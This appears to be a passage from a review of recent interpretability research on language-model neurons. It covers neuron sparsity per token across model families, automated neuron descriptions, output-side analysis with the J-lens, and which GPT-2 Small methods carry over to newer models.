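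Transcoders still had some clear advantages. The researchers picked the unit that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases, then checked whether the phrase appeared where that unit was most active. The phrase appeared there for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. Neuron features were also much rarer in early layers, and neurons were as easy to interpret as features only at their strongest activations.

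### How many neurons a model needs on each token

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who like Cammarata work at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested how many activations can be removed from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

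If the normal loss were 2 nats, a 2.9% rise in loss would add 0.058 nats and raise perplexity by about 6%. The set of kept neurons also changes from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons. It therefore doesn't support the odd control in Nandan and colleagues' paper, which, read literally, would remove the same 94% of GPT-2 Small's neurons on every token.

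A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), kept the 2.9% limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to stay within it. In all four families of dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers), larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 and 286,000 |
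| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed on each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in a larger one. The smallest model needs about 14,000 neurons, which implies a total of about 37,000, roughly as many as GPT-2 Small has. If GPT-2 Small is similar, it also needs more than a third of its neurons on each token, but the Gemma neurons are gated and the two models differ in many other ways.

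If a larger model needs a smaller share of its neurons for each prediction, each neuron matters on fewer tokens, which should make it easier to describe. But if the number of neurons needed rises, a full explanation of any one prediction gets longer. The 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuit explain only a choice between two verb forms, a small part of what the model predicts about ordinary text.

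Goodfire's figure also depends on the model it chose. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons counting the shared expert, although ranking all the neurons together would lower this to 12%. *The Expert Strikes Back* also found that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models.

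Part of that difference may come from the router, because an expert receives only some of the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not yet run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

### Descriptions and the text behind them

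Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, a second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

This looks much better than OpenAI's 2023 results, but random text is an easy comparison. The GPT-2 XL neuron described as "days of the week" did not fire on Thursday, and a test against random passages would rarely expose that. A third test is more demanding and resembles OpenAI's ablation score. Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description. Where the neuron was highly active, this undid 73% of the ablation damage that could be undone.

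Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. In Cammarata's account, a neuron expands from one concept into neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

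Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before it stops counting. A neuron for the Titanic responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone else might reasonably call those separate functions. Firing thresholds in GPT-2 Small raise the same problem, but the judgement about what counts as one concept is harder to express as a number.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results may hold only for the kind of text that Goodfire used. The post asks for tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It reports no experiments of its own. But the BERT study shows that the worry is reasonable, since neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each collection of text. It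 is also a practical concern, because one reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate what it will do in situations that nobody has tested.

### One output for several kinds of input

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, concentrated on what neurons write. They used the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It extends logit attribution to neurons far from the output. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, researchers nudge the residual stream at layer $\ell$, record how the final layer's state changes, and average the result over many prompts. This gives a matrix $J_\ell$, and token $w$'s score for a neuron becomes

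$$s_w = u_w \cdot J_\ell\, w_{out}$$

Ordinary logit attribution is the case where $J_\ell$ leaves the vector unchanged.

In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is compatible with neurons firing on many unrelated inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, neuron 28.2760 is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote one of the Gospels. The prompts have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases through negative activations. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

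Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, though these neurons mostly represented related concepts. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, reported about four knowledge neurons per fact in BERT. Shone and Dunlap's result fits the finding by Niu and colleagues that changing so few neurons seldom changes the answer.

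In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer the models' behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

### What transfers from GPT-2 Small

Most of the methods for GPT-2 Small also work on newer models, with some changes:

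| Method | What changes in newer models |
|---|---|
| Ablating one neuron | The layer's output is still a sum with one term per neuron. With experts, the replacement average can cover all tokens or only those that reach the neuron's expert. |
| Reading top-activating text | Positive and negative activations need separate lists. |
| Logit attribution | Both ends of the token list matter, because a strong negative activation raises the tokens with negative scores. |
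| Freezing the final LayerNorm denominator | Many newer models use a version of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean, but it still has a denominator to freeze. |
| Matching neurons across training runs | This needs several copies of a model trained from different seeds, which are expensive to produce at large sizes. |

Specific findings have a more mixed record. The shift from prediction neurons to suppression neurons near the end of the model has the broadest support, since Lad and colleagues counted both types in 11 models. Entropy neurons also exist in several other model families. Universal neurons were much rarer in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M than in GPT-2 Small. In these cases the type of neuron carries over, but researchers have to find the individual neurons again in each model. Researchers have not yet done a comparable search in a newer model for Gibson's first-layer context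 neurons or for the neurons in Balogh's account of layer 11.

It is also unclear whether neurons look more interpretable now because the models changed or because the methods improved. Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits in the same model by measuring better, which supports the second explanation. Cammarata's work on image models supports the first. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If language models changed in a similar way, GPT-2 Small's neurons may be harder to interpret than those of its successors. Running the 2026 description tests on GPT-2 Small would help separate the two explanations.
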